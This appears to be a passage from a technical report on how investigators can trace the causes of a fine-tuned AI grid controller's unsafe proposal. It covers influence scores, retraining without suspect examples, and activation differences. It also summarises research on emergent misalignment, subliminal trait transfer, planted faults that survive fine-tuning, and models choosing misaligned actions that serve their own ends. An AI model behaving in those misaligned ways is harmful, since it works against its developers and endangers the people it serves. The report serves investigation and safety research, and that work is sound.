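The gradient on the left is the direction in which the weights would have to move to make the proposal more likely. The gradient on the right, with the minus sign, is the direction in which training on the example would push them. The score is positive if the two directions agree.

The matrix between them corrects for curvature. H is again the Hessian, here of the error on the whole training set, and ε is a small number that keeps the calculation stable. Where the error grows steeply as the weights move, the correction shrinks that part of the score, because the other examples limit how far the weights move.

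Suppose a model has two weights, and increasing either one makes the bad proposal more likely at the same rate. Example P raises the first weight by 2, and example Q raises the second by 1. Without the correction, P scores 2 and Q scores 1. If the curvature is 10 for the first weight and 1 for the second, and ε is negligible, the correction lowers P's score to 0.2 and leaves Q's at 1. Q now ranks above P as a suspected cause, because the rest of the data would have reversed most of P's increase to the first weight.

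For real models, H is far too large to calculate in full. Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026), in *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, calculated gradients only for the adapter's weights and approximated the curvature. They also tried a simpler score that ignores curvature, the cosine of the angle between the two gradients. The simpler score was only slightly worse when they tested both by retraining.

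Preference training needs a different version, since each example is a pair of plans. *Towards Understanding Valuable Preference Data for Large Language Model Alignment* (2025) works out the influence score for the training objective that Chehade and Zhu used. If g<sup>+</sup> and g<sup>−</sup> are the gradients of the log probabilities of the better and the worse plan, the gradient of the error on a pair is

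$$\nabla_\theta \ell = -\beta\,\sigma(-\beta m)\,(g^{+}-g^{-})$$

Here m is how much further the model favours the better plan than it did before preference training, β is a setting, and σ is a function that converts any number into one between 0 and 1. A pair in which the better plan opens line A and the worse one opens nothing pushes the model towards opening the line. Chehade and Zhu ranked plans by voltage alone, so the plan marked better in a pair could improve voltages but overload a neighbouring line. Investigators of a controller built this way would want to look for such pairs among the highest scores.

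The factor in front of the gradients in the formula shrinks as the model learns a pair. With β at 0.1, as in Chehade and Zhu's training, the factor is 0.05 for a pair about which the model has learned nothing, and about 0.005 when m has reached 30. If investigators calculate scores from the finished model, the pairs it learned most thoroughly may get low scores even though they caused much of the change in the model during training.

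Wei and colleagues consider this problem in general terms. They argue that with only the final model nobody can go back and measure what an example contributed during training. What investigators can measure is how sensitive the finished model is to the example now. The yardstick they propose is further training. Starting from the finished weights, they continue training once on all the examples and once without example i, and compare the results:

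$$a_i = \mathbb{E}\big[\gamma(x,\theta_{\text{without } i}) - \gamma(x,\theta_{\text{all}})\big]$$

The average is over different random orders of the data. Subtracting the result of the run with all the examples removes any change that extra training would have caused anyway.

They compared eight quick scoring methods with this yardstick, averaging over 100 random orders. Scores that used gradients alone often matched well after a little further training, but the match decayed as training continued. Scores that included curvature held up longer but never matched as well as the best of the others. Agreement was much lower on an image model and a fine-tuned text model than on the small models they trained on tables of numbers. They concede that one could argue there was no real similarity on those two models. A high influence score is therefore a reason to test an example, but by itself it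 is weak evidence that the example taught the controller anything.

### Scoring examples without the weights

An operator that uses a hosted model cannot access its gradients. It could fine-tune an open-weight model on the same examples, calculate the attribution scores on this substitute, and hope they apply to the hosted model. *Exploring Training Data Attribution under Limited Access Constraints* (Zhang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) tests how well this works.

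Their measure was the linear datamodeling score. To calculate it, a researcher draws random subsets of the training data, 50 in these tests, and retrains the target model on each. For every subset S<sub>j</sub> there are then two numbers: the retrained model's actual output f<sub>j</sub> on a test input, and a prediction made by adding up the scores τ<sub>i</sub> of the examples in the subset. The datamodeling score is the rank correlation between the two:

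$$\text{LDS} = \text{rank correlation}\Big(f_j(x),\ \sum_{i\in S_j}\tau_i\Big)$$

A score of 1 means the method ranks the 50 retrained models perfectly by their output, and a score of 0 means it has no predictive value.

One target was ResNet-9, a small image classifier. A substitute with the same design scored 0.32. Wider, deeper and smaller versions scored between 0.28 and 0.32, and even a version with 1.5% of the weights reached 0.21. ResNet-18 scored only 0.10, although it is also called a ResNet and is about the same size as the deeper version. A substitute therefore has to resemble the target more closely than just belonging to the same broad family, and vendors of closed models often do not publish the details an operator would need to match.

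Training the substitute to imitate the target's outputs barely helped. The imitators' answers became more like the target's, but the score for the exact copy of ResNet-9, for example, rose only from 0.32 to 0.33. The scores depend on gradients, which can differ between two models that give similar answers. This is a problem for an operator of a hosted model, who can copy only the model's answers.

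The team also calculated scores on GPT-2, an early open language model, without fine-tuning it. These scores reached 0.18, compared with 0.16 for the fine-tuned version. The gap is too small to show that the untuned model is better, but investigators who have an open base model and the examples could begin scoring without waiting for the operator's adapter.

Paulo and colleagues give more reason for caution with substitute models. They scored the same fine-tuning examples on models from several developers. Scores from two runs of the same model, differing only by chance, had a correlation of 0.75 to 0.85. For a set of bad advice about cars, most pairs of different models had correlations between 0.3 and 0.6, and for career and educational advice some were negative. Scores were not clearly more similar between models from the same developer. Another model's scores helped in choosing which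 examples to remove, but less than the model's own scores did. An operator of a hosted model faces a similar problem, because any substitute will have had different pretraining.

The datamodeling score measures how well a method predicts the behaviour of models trained in a certain way. Zhang, Deng and colleagues note that it cannot be used to judge an explanation of one particular trained model. This also limits its use after an accident, because an investigation starts from one particular model.

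More fundamentally, all of these experiments gave the researcher the complete training data. The team excluded cases with missing data because there would be nothing to score. A substitute can partly make up for missing weights, but not for the vendor's missing data.

### Training again without the suspect examples

A removal test repeats the fine-tuning without the highest-scoring examples and measures whether the behaviour changes. It needs the examples and a way to run the fine-tuning, but not the weights. Removing any examples changes a model slightly, so the test has to include runs that leave out an equal number at random. Chance also affects each run, so investigators have to repeat each one several times.

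Paulo and colleagues did this with a 7-billion-weight OLMo model and 5,900 examples of bad career advice. After fine-tuning, about 45% of its answers to varied questions were harmful, as rated by another model. They then tried different ways of choosing a fifth of the examples to remove, and trained 12 models for each, using every combination of four random starting points and three orders of the data.

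Removing a random fifth of the examples hardly changed the rate. Removing the fifth with the highest influence scores lowered it to about 40%, and removing the fifth with the lowest scores raised it to almost 55%. Repeating some of the remaining examples, so that every model had the same number of training steps, made almost no difference. The examples selected by score therefore affected the rate more than a random selection did.

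The reduction was still only five percentage points, and another result helps explain why. Training on a random 5% of the data produced about the same rate of harmful answers as training on all of it. When many examples teach the same thing, a model can still learn it after some are removed. An investigator who removes 20 suspect examples and finds no change therefore cannot conclude that the data was harmless. It would be worth removing more examples and testing again, or checking whether the suspect examples alone produce the fault.

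Masud and Parvez kept every training answer intact but told the training program to ignore the model's errors on the 40% of tokens with the highest scores. The model trained this way gave harmful answers 0.4% of the time, compared with 8.6% after ordinary fine-tuning and 8.0% when the program ignored a random 40%. They ran each version only once, on a small model. Their random control matched the number of tokens ignored but not how much the model could learn from them. High-scoring tokens tend to be hard to predict, so ignoring them removed an unusually large share of what there was to learn. A better control would ignore other tokens that are equally hard to predict.

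Chehade and Zhu's two rounds used about two million training tokens, so an operator could repeat them dozens of times if the hosted service permits it. OpenAI's *Fine Tuning* lists a seed among the optional settings of a training job, so an operator can plan a series of runs with different seeds. But according to OpenAI, organizations that had not fine-tuned on its self-service platform before 7 May 2026 can no longer start, so an investigation body with a new account cannot run the test itself. On 2 July OpenAI also excluded organizations that had not sent a request to a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days. If it applies this rule continuously, a utility that switches its controller off after an accident could lose the ability to retrain it two months later, even before the general cut-off in January 2027.

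### Reading the difference in activations

As a model processes text, each layer passes a long list of numbers, its activations, to the next. Investigators who have both the base model and the fine-tuned model can give them the same text and subtract one set of activations from the other. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, did so with text that had nothing to do with the fine-tuning. They fed 10,000 samples of ordinary text to both models and averaged the differences in the middle layer for each of the first five tokens:

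$$\bar\delta_j = \text{average of }\big(h_j^{\text{tuned}} - h_j^{\text{base}}\big)$$

Here h<sub>j</sub> is the list of activations at token j. To interpret the average difference, they converted it into the words it makes more likely, and they also added an enlarged copy of it to the fine-tuned model's activations while the model was writing. With this addition, a model fine-tuned on risky financial advice answered a request for a joke about a barista with talk of high-growth stocks and tripling the risk.

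The team tested this on 33 models that researchers had fine-tuned for narrow purposes, such as believing false facts about baking. They gave the results to an AI agent, let it ask each pair of models up to five questions, and asked it to work out what the fine-tuning had been for. It identified the general purpose of 91% of the models. An agent without the activation differences identified only 39%, even with 50 questions. The first agent was less successful with detail, giving a largely accurate account of only 30% of the models.

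The traces mostly vanished when the team mixed unrelated text into the fine-tuning data. Unrelated text equal to a tenth of the fine-tuning data weakened them considerably, and with equal amounts the agents could no longer reliably identify even the general purpose of the fine-tuning. The broad training that turns a language model into a chat assistant left few traces or none. A clear trace is good evidence of narrow fine-tuning, but if there is no trace, investigators can conclude little about what the model learned.

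For the controller in the invented case, the method would probably reveal that somebody had fine-tuned the model on power lines, which the utility could have told the investigators. It would be more useful if a contractor had done the fine-tuning and could not produce the data, or if investigators suspected that the deployed model had been trained on different examples from those in the file. Unlike influence scores and removal tests, the method requires no training examples, but it requires the weights of both models, so nobody outside the vendor can use it on a closed model.

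### Controllers trained by reinforcement learning

Chehade and Zhu's preference training used a fixed set of pairs, which investigators can score and remove. Another operator might instead use reinforcement learning, in which the model generates plans and is rewarded for those that pass a grid simulation. The training data would then consist of the model's own answers.

In *Which Rollout Taught It That?*, Nautiyal tests whether scores can find the answers responsible for a behaviour in this situation. He trained a 1.5-billion-weight Qwen model to respond to the nonsense word "frobnitz" with "QZXBT". He introduced the association with ten supervised examples, then gave a bonus to some of the answers that contained "QZXBT" during the first 200 of 1,000 reinforcement learning steps. He therefore knew exactly which answers a good method should find. In three training runs, the gradient-based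 methods were right 38 to 42% of the time, while picking answers at random would be right about 9% of the time.

A control casts doubt on this apparent success. Nautiyal also ranked the training steps by gradient size alone, using no information about the behaviour he was looking for. This ranking was right 39 to 42% of the time and beat the best targeted method in two of the three runs. In the form of reinforcement learning he used, the model learns nothing from a group of answers that all earn the same reward. The bonuses made the rewards unequal, so the steps with bonuses had larger gradients. The scores had found the steps in which the model was learning anything at all.

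Scoring each answer separately produced unstable results. On a scale where 0.5 is chance, one trained model's first batch of answers scored 0.62, and a second batch scored 0.53, which was too close to chance to count. An investigator who ran only the first batch could have reported a finding that the second did not support.

Removal worked much better in an earlier, closely matched set of runs. Retraining without the rewarded answers lowered the rate of the behaviour by 15 to 35 percentage points, while removing an equal number of other answers had no effect. Nautiyal knew which answers to remove because he had planted the cause himself, but investigators would have to guess. Investigators may also lack the text of the answers. Nautiyal's logs stored only fingerprints of the text, so he had to generate new answers for part of the analysis. An operator that trains by reinforcement learning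 should keep the text and reward of every answer.

This single study used a small model and an artificial behaviour, so results may differ in larger systems. But its controls take little compute, and an influence score from reinforcement learning would be hard to trust if it had not outperformed a ranking by gradient size.

### What each method needs

The table assumes the operator has kept its fine-tuning examples. A sealed model on the operator's premises falls somewhere between the two arrangements, depending on its licence.

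| Method | Hosted model | Downloaded weights | Claim it can support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run the base and fine-tuned models on the accident input | Yes, while the vendor serves both | Yes | Fine-tuning as a whole changed the probability of the decision on this base model |
| Reduce or remove the adapter | Only if the vendor does it | Yes, if the operator kept the adapter | The same, with hardware and software held constant |
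| Influence scores | Only through a substitute | Yes | These examples are worth testing |
| Retrain without chosen examples | Yes, while the vendor accepts training jobs | Yes | These examples changed the probability of the decision on this base model |
| Activation differences | No | Yes, even without the examples | The fine-tuning was about this general subject |

### A removal test for line A

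The utility in the invented case uses a hosted model, so its investigators can use the first and fourth methods and get rough influence scores from a substitute model. Suppose the vendor still accepts training jobs. The utility fine-tuned its controller on 400 examples, and in 120 of them the correct answer was to open line A. The investigators fine-tune an open-weight model on the same 400 examples and score each one by its influence on the August proposal. They write down the 40 with the highest scores before retraining, so they cannot try several lists and report the one that works best.

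Next, they repeat the fine-tuning on the vendor's base model 48 times, 12 for each row of the table below. For the random removals, they draw a new set of 40 each time. They run every finished model 400 times on the August input. All the numbers are invented.

| Fine-tuning data | Average probability of proposing line A | Standard deviation between runs |
|---|---|---|
| All 400 examples | 0.58 | 0.08 |
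| Without 40 chosen at random | 0.56 | 0.08 |
| Without 40 chosen at random from the 120 that open line A | 0.44 | 0.09 |
| Without the 40 with the highest scores | 0.21 | 0.09 |

The top row shows that the deployed controller, which made the proposal with probability 0.60, was typical of models trained on this data. If those models had averaged 0.20, the controller would have been an unlucky result of chance in training, and investigators would have had less reason to blame particular examples.

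Removing the high-scoring examples lowered the probability by 0.35 compared with removing random ones, with a 95% interval of 0.28 to 0.42. Part of this drop is because all 40 high-scoring examples open line A, and a model that has seen fewer such examples will open the line less often. The third row measures that effect, and removing the high-scoring examples lowered the probability by a further 0.23, give or take 0.08. The drop therefore also depended on which of these examples the investigators removed. When they read the 40 examples, they found that 34 came from the cooler months, when lines B and C could safely carry more.

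Before recommending that the utility delete the examples, the investigators should test the retrained models on other recorded situations. The examples were correct for the days they describe, and without them the controller might fail to open line A when it should. Adding hot-weather examples in which the right answer is to open nothing may be a better fix, and the utility can test it with another dozen runs.

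The investigators could defend this statement: "Forty listed examples in the utility's fine-tuning data contributed to the controller's tendency to propose opening line A. In 12 repetitions of the fine-tuning on the same base model without them, the probability of that proposal on the accident input averaged 0.21, compared with 0.56 in 12 repetitions without 40 randomly chosen examples." They cannot say that the 40 examples "caused" the fault, because the controller still made the bad proposal about one time in five without them. They also cannot report that the vendor's model was sound, because they changed only the examples, and the same 400 might have done little harm on another base model, as the two-by-two comparison of base models and fine-tuning showed.

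## Faults inherited from the vendor's training

The removal test traced part of the controller's fault to 40 of the utility's own training examples. The vendor's training may also have contributed, but investigators cannot check this by retraining the base model without some of the vendor's examples.

An inherited fault is a harmful tendency in a fine-tuned controller that depends on something the base model acquired in vendor training. After the same fine-tuning, a base model that lacked this feature would show the fault rarely or never. An inherited fault can take three forms:

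- *Visible*: the base model already makes the bad decision when somebody asks it to decide.
- *Hidden*: the base model has the tendency but seldom shows it, perhaps because it usually replies with general advice. Almost any fine-tuning that teaches it to give a definite answer will bring the tendency out.
- *Joint*: the base model has no such tendency, and the operator's examples would do little harm on another base model, but the fault appears when the two come together.

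Running the base model and the finished controller on the accident input cannot separate a hidden fault from a joint one, because the probability rises from low to high in both cases. Investigators also need to fine-tune the vendor's model on a neutral set of examples. For the invented utility, these would use the same reply format, include no hot days, and have "open a line" as the right answer half the time. The probability of the bad proposal might then look like this (the numbers are invented):

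| Form of the fault | Base model | After neutral fine-tuning | After the utility's fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visible | 0.55 | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| Hidden | 0.05 | 0.55 | 0.60 |
| Joint | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.60 |

No set of examples is perfectly neutral, and a middle result of 0.30 would be hard to classify. But whether the fault is joint or hidden affects the repair. The utility can probably fix a joint fault by changing its examples. If the fault is hidden, harmless examples are not enough, and the utility has to add examples that train the tendency away. Other operators may also have brought out the same hidden fault with different data.

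### Whether biases follow the pretrained model

Researchers often use "base model" for a model that has had only pretraining. This report calls such models "pretrained models" to distinguish them from the models vendors deliver, which have normally had the vendor's later training as well.

Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) investigated where language models get biases that resemble human ones in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*. One such bias is anchoring, where a model may recommend allocating more money if the question mentions 74%. The study compared answers to each question with and without such a nudge and scored the difference on a scale from −1 to 1, where 0 means no bias.

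The researchers took two pretrained models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, and the two sets of instructions and answers that their developers had used for fine-tuning. They fine-tuned each model on each set three times, with different random seeds, and tested the resulting twelve models for 32 biases. If the fine-tuning data determined the biases, models with the same fine-tuning data should have similar scores. If pretraining determined them, the OLMo models should have similar scores whatever their fine-tuning data.

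To compare the two groupings, the team used the silhouette score. For each model it is

$$s = \frac{b-a}{\max(a,b)}$$

where a is the model's average distance from the rest of its group and b its average distance from the other group. The average over all models is near 1 when the groups are tight and far apart, and near 0 when the grouping means nothing.

Grouping by pretrained model scored 0.104, grouping by fine-tuning data 0.028, and random grouping 0.014. Only grouping by pretrained model was clearly better than chance. When the team scored each test scenario separately, the gap narrowed, with grouping by pretrained model at 0.066 and grouping by fine-tuning data at 0.034. Both then beat chance, so the fine-tuning data also had some effect.

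These scores are all low. Models with different pretraining were on average only about 12% further apart than models with the same pretraining. OLMo and T5 also differ in design and size, so the result concerns the pretrained model as a whole and not just its data. The team found the same pattern in versions of Llama 2 and Mistral that other people had fine-tuned in full, so it is less likely that the team's own use of adapters caused it.

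Some of the biases looked like hidden faults. In one test of belief bias, the habit of judging an argument by whether its conclusion is believable, both pretrained models scored close to zero. After their original fine-tuning, T5 scored 0.50 and OLMo −0.32. When Itzhak and colleagues swapped the fine-tuning data, most models kept the direction associated with their pretrained model. Something in pretraining seems to have set that direction, although nobody could have detected it from the pretrained models' answers.

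In *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases*, Gupta, Zhang and colleagues (2026) added a misleading cue to multiple-choice questions, such as a remark that the answer is probably C, and counted how often models abandoned a correct answer for the suggested one. They compared pretrained models from five families with versions that the developers had trained further to follow instructions. In four of the families, the pretrained model switched no more than 4% as often as the further-trained version. The pretrained Llama model, for example, switched 11 times and the further-trained one about 5,950 times. Qwen was the one exception, with 5,580 switches before the later training and about 3,680 after it.

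These figures are counts rather than rates, so they may exaggerate the contrast. A pretrained model that answered few of the questions correctly without the cue had few correct answers to abandon. But the team also searched the models' activations for traces of the cue and found only weak ones in the four pretrained models. Later training therefore seems to have done more than reveal a tendency that was already fully formed.

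The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Itzhak and colleagues asked which models have similar biases after fine-tuning, while Gupta and colleagues asked when a bias becomes strong. A bias could grow during later training and still take its direction from pretraining. The vendor usually carries out both stages before it delivers the model, so the dispute matters less to an operator than to the vendor's engineers, who have to know which stage to change.

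### Changing only the vendor's data

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) varied the pretraining data while holding everything else constant, which neither of the experiments above did. They trained four models of 6.9 billion weights from scratch on about 550 billion tokens each, varying only the text about AI systems. They then gave the models scenarios with two possible actions, one of them misaligned, meaning that it served the AI's own ends against its developers' intentions.

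A model trained on ordinary web text chose the misaligned action 45% of the time. Filtering out most text about AI reduced this to 31%. Adding invented documents about well-behaved AI systems, about 1% of the data, reduced it to 9%, while adding the same amount about badly behaved systems raised it to 51%. The added documents described situations like those in the questions, but the documents about well-behaved systems also lowered the rate from 40% to 6% on questions the team had written no documents for.

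All four models then received identical later training. When instructed in the system prompt to behave well, the ordinary model still chose the misaligned action 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the model pretrained on documents depicting good behaviour. A small part of the pretraining data had changed behaviour, and later training did not erase the change.

In one result, however, the model with extra text about badly behaved AI did better than the ordinary model after the later training. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier for later training to correct. Whatever the reason, an investigator who found a lot of reckless advice in a vendor's corpus could not assume that it had made the finished model more reckless.

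With one model of each kind, chance may also explain the smaller differences. Each run took about 20,000 hours of processor time on Nvidia H100 chips, so an investigation body is unlikely to repeat the experiment, even on a model this small.

Robots can also inherit faults from their base models. In *Inject Once Survive Later*, Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2026) found that faults planted in these models survived fine-tuning on clean data, with average success rates of 91.0% in simulation and 79.8% on real robot tasks.

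### Emergent misalignment

Fine-tuning a model on a narrow task sometimes makes it behave badly on unrelated ones, an effect called emergent misalignment. In the best-known case, researchers fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o to write code with security holes, and it began to give hostile or deceitful answers to questions unrelated to programming.

In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) repeated this experiment with GPT-4o and twelve open models. They trained one copy of each model on insecure code and another on secure code, then asked both to complete sentences, including one about what they would do if someone betrayed their trust. The secure copy of DeepSeek-V3.1 described ending the friendship, while the insecure copy described threatening the person with a gun. The effect appeared in GPT-4o, but among the open models only DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B showed it in both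 training runs. Three others showed it in one.

The same examples therefore caused broad harm in some models, but the test detected none in others. The two-by-two table of base models and fine-tuning illustrated this kind of interaction, which fits the definition of a joint fault.

Researchers still disagree about what makes a base model susceptible. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), from researchers at OpenAI, links the effect to a pattern of activations they call a "toxic persona". The OpenAI pretraining documents that activated it most strongly quoted morally questionable characters. On this account, the model learns the persona in pretraining and fine-tuning amplifies it. Li, Dai and colleagues reject that explanation in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026). They found that the closer a question was to the fine-tuning examples in the original model's internal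 representation, the more malign the fine-tuned model's answer was. The correlation between distance and malignity averaged −0.73 over 12 combinations of model and data.

In both accounts, the earlier model contributes to the outcome. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, used a model's activations before fine-tuning to predict 20 to 50% of the variation in its scores across questions afterwards. That leaves at least half of the variation unexplained, and the same model behaved differently after fine-tuning on different data.

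*Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues, 2026) controlled both pretraining and fine-tuning by training a small model from scratch on an artificial language. When more of the pretraining examples showed the unwanted behaviour, fine-tuning on a hard task spread it more broadly. An artificial language is very different from a power grid, but the experiment shows that the vendor's pretraining data can change the effect of later fine-tuning.

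Measured rates of misalignment are hard to compare between studies. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) point out in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* that these rates depend on a small set of questions, the model that judges the answers and the cut-off for counting an answer as misaligned. All of these experiments tested text models on conversation or artificial tasks, and none tested whether an optimizer's line-switching plans could have a similar effect on a controller.

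### Subliminal learning

Training data can also pass a trait from one model to another without containing any sign of it, an effect called subliminal learning. In the usual experiment, researchers tell a language model that it loves cats and have it continue sequences of random-looking numbers. They discard any reply that contains anything other than numbers. They then train a second model on the remaining replies, and it often starts naming the cat as its favourite animal.

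It works best when teacher and student begin as the same model, and a little algebra suggests why. Let both start from weights θ<sub>0</sub>, and suppose the teacher's training has moved its weights by a small amount Δ. Write J for the matrix that converts a small change of weights into the resulting change of output on the number prompts. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about JΔ. If the student reduces the squared difference by one step of size η, its weights change by

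$$\delta = \eta\, J^\top J\,\Delta \qquad\text{so}\qquad \Delta^\top\delta = \eta\,\lVert J\Delta\rVert^2 \ge 0$$

The student never moves away from the teacher's change, even though the prompts concern only numbers. If that change includes a preference for cats, the student may acquire some of that preference. A student with different starting weights has a different J, so the guarantee no longer holds.

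In most experiments, models have not passed traits to unrelated models through training data that has nothing to do with those traits. In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026), training Qwen models on numbers generated by OLMo models, or the reverse, transferred no animal preference. *Beyond Owls* (2026) reports that a Qwen student became much better at counting letters after training on a skilled Qwen teacher's answers to unrelated questions, with accuracy rising from about 27% to 60% in the best arrangement. A Nemotron student did not improve. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) argues that transfer requires shared starting weights.

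A shared base model makes the transfer far stronger, but it no longer looks strictly necessary. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) trained thousands of small student models from teachers with the same or different origins. When teacher and student were the same Pythia model, 97% of students came to favour the teacher's favourite animal more than any comparison student did, with a median gain among them of 35.3 percentage points. Between Pythia and OLMo models, 14% did, with a median gain of 2.5 points.

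The fine-tuning method also matters. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) trained student models on the same 25,800 number sequences. A student with all its weights free to change named the cat 3% of the time, while one trained through the smallest possible adapter named it 87% of the time. Hosted services often fine-tune through adapters, though usually larger ones.

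The invented utility's answers came from an optimizer, so subliminal learning is an unlikely explanation for its fault. An operator would be at greater risk if a contractor had used a copy of the vendor's model to write or select the answers. Feng and colleagues also studied a method that passes on a bias merely by choosing which preference pairs to keep from an existing set.

### The argument by elimination

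An operator whose data looks clean will be tempted by a short argument:

1. The fine-tuning data contain no cause of the fault.
2. Every cause of the fault lies in vendor training or in fine-tuning.
3. So vendor training is the cause.

The vendor can use the same reasoning in reverse. Its base model passed every test, so the fine-tuning must be to blame.

The operator would usually defend the first premise by saying that experts read the examples and found nothing wrong. Subliminal learning shows that reading is not enough, and it can fail even when the data is ordinary. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues fine-tuned a model on human-written answers to chemistry questions from a public forum. Even the answers with the most reader votes produced some misalignment, although those with the fewest produced more. Experts can also miss gaps in the data, because each of the utility's examples might be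 correct while the set contains too few hot afternoons.

A removal test that leaves the fault in place would not establish the premise either, since the remaining examples may teach the same thing.

The argument also has a gap, because its first premise covers only fine-tuning *data*, while its second covers all of fine-tuning, including the settings and the length of training. Schreiber and Goldstein found that models had on average learned 93% of the coding task before any misalignment appeared, so stopping then would have avoided it with the same data. In GPT-4o, a much lower learning rate removed 76.5% of the misalignment and kept nearly all of the skill. The misalignment may therefore have come from the operator's choices or the vendor's default settings, even if the same examples would have been harmless in a different run.

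The second premise leaves out everything that happens after training. A faulty sensor can send the wrong temperature, and server load can change a close decision. The prompt can matter more than either. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained a Qwen student on numbers generated by a wolf-loving teacher, using a system prompt that called the student ChatGPT. Under that prompt, the trained student mentioned wolves in 97.9% of its answers. When the prompt called it Qwen, the figure was 0.9%, lower than before training. Feng and colleagues dispute the claim in the paper's title, but not this result. A software update that changed one line of the controller's system prompt the week before the accident could therefore have made the fault appear without changing any weights.

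Investigators can use replay to rule out many of these outside causes if the operator kept the complete input and the old instructions. They can correct the sensor reading or restore the earlier prompt and see whether the fault goes away.

Interaction is the most serious problem for the argument because it affects what the first premise means. If a fault arises from the vendor's training and the examples together, changing the examples would prevent it, so they are a cause even if every one of them is correct. The argument assumes that data without errors cannot be a cause, which is false in that case.

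A stricter argument by elimination does work. If the vendor's model shows the fault at the same rate after many quite different kinds of fine-tuning, and replay has excluded outside causes, then the operator's examples make no difference and the fault comes from the base model. But investigators with these results have already shown this directly by experiment, so they no longer need the elimination.

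### Fine-tuning another base model on the same data

Outsiders can make the substitution behind the two-by-two table without the vendor's help. If other base models fine-tuned on the same examples produce the bad proposal far less often, the fault is very probably inherited.

The choice of substitute model can determine the result. In Schreiber and Goldstein's experiments, consistent misalignment appeared only in open models above 200 billion weights. An investigator who replaced a large model with an open one of 8 billion weights would probably have seen the fault disappear, and might have blamed the large model's training data when size was the better explanation. It is safer to use several substitutes, at least one of comparable size. Each should also do about as well as the original on ordinary days, because a model that has not learned the task will rarely propose line A for any reason.

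Subliminal learning can make this test give the wrong result. Suppose a contractor generated the training answers with the vendor's model, using a prompt that urged it to act decisively. A controller built on the same model could pick up that habit from the answers, while a substitute from another vendor would not. The fault would then appear to come from the base model, even though the contractor's prompt had put it into the data. Investigators can check for this by having people or an optimizer write the answers again from scratch and fine-tuning the vendor's model on those.

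If the fault appears on every base model, the operator's examples are the most likely cause. But the fault could still come from the vendors' training, because vendors train on overlapping web text and sometimes on the output of one another's models. Gupta and colleagues note that earlier Qwen models were used to help filter and write the pretraining data for a later one. Two models with different names may therefore have inherited the same fault.

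A clear difference between base models would justify a warning to other operators, but it would not show the vendor's engineers where to start looking for the fault, because the models differ in pretraining data, later training, size and design.

### Testing other products built on the same model

Other operators may have fine-tuned the same base model on their own data. If investigators can adapt the conditions from the August afternoon to each operator's grid and run them through its controller, they can approximate the neutral fine-tuning test without any new training.

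Say that four of five controllers built on the vendor's model make an unsafe proposal, and none of five built on other models does. If the choice of model made no difference, all four faulty controllers would fall in the vendor's group with a probability of

$$\frac{\binom{5}{4}}{\binom{10}{4}} = \frac{5}{210} \approx 0.024$$

That is fairly strong evidence from ten controllers, but only if the two groups are otherwise alike. The four utilities may have bought their training examples from the same consultant or copied the same prompt from the vendor's manual. Investigators would have to ask about this before blaming the model.

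Investigators also have to decide which products to test. When Askin and colleagues fine-tuned models on bad answers, the misalignment spread more readily to other topics than to other kinds of task. Models trained to give bad medical advice also tended to give bad financial advice, but were less likely to write bad summaries. If inherited faults spread the same way, which nobody has shown, a railway controller that chooses actions would be a better comparison than a program that summarizes power-grid reports.

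Owners may refuse to take part, and only the vendor is likely to know who they all are. The test has a practical advantage over the others, because any faulty controller it finds can be switched off. A shared fault again suggests that the problem was in the model as delivered, but does not show what in its training caused it.

### Looking for the vendor's data

To get closer to the data, an investigator might ask whether a particular document was in the vendor's corpus. Perhaps an old operating manual advises opening line A whenever its neighbours are lightly loaded and has no section on heat. A membership test estimates whether a model was trained on such a document. The simplest version measures how well the model predicts the text:

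$$m(d) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\log p_\theta(w_t \mid w_{<t})$$

A document used in training should score higher than a similar one that was not, but finding one that is similar enough is difficult. A manual full of standard phrases will score well whether or not the model was trained on it, and if all the comparison documents are more recent, the test may detect only the difference in date.

Membership inference tests, which try to determine whether a document was in a model's training data, work poorly on large language models. *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (Duan et al., 2024) tried several on the Pythia models, whose training data is public, and in most settings they barely beat guessing. A model is usually trained on each document only once or a few times among billions, so it retains little that is specific to that document. Stronger tests require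 training many comparison models with and without the document, which no outsider can do for a large closed model.

An example shows how little a weak test adds. Suppose it flags 15% of the documents that were in the corpus and 10% of those that were not. If an investigator began by thinking that the manual was as likely as not to have been included, a positive result raises the probability to

$$\frac{0.15}{0.15+0.10} = 0.60$$

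Many hosts also do not return the token probabilities required for the calculation. Word-for-word reproduction of several pages of the manual is much better evidence, although the text may have come from a copy or a quotation in the training data.

Investigators with no particular document in mind can search a substitute corpus. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, did this for four open-weight models whose pretraining data is undisclosed. They identified features of the models' activations that could switch on misaligned behaviour, then searched a million pages from an open corpus for the documents that activated these features most strongly. They found many stories about villains and domination. OpenAI's researchers had been able to run the corresponding search on the company's own data.

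Vetter and colleagues then fine-tuned models on the pages they had found. This did not reliably reproduce the misalignment, but fine-tuning on questions and answers that a language model had written from the same material did. A page can therefore be about the same subject as a fault without having caused it, and it is also uncertain whether the vendor ever used that page.

Both methods also require text that people outside the vendor can obtain. If the controller's bias towards action came from the raters who compared pairs of answers during the vendor's later training, those comparisons are in the vendor's files and not on the web, so an outsider has no text to test.

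## Model cards, data summaries and records of provenance

Investigators who cannot get the vendor's data have to rely on what the vendor has written down about it. A provenance record is a record of where a model or dataset came from and what people did to it. In the invented case, such records could help to establish five things:

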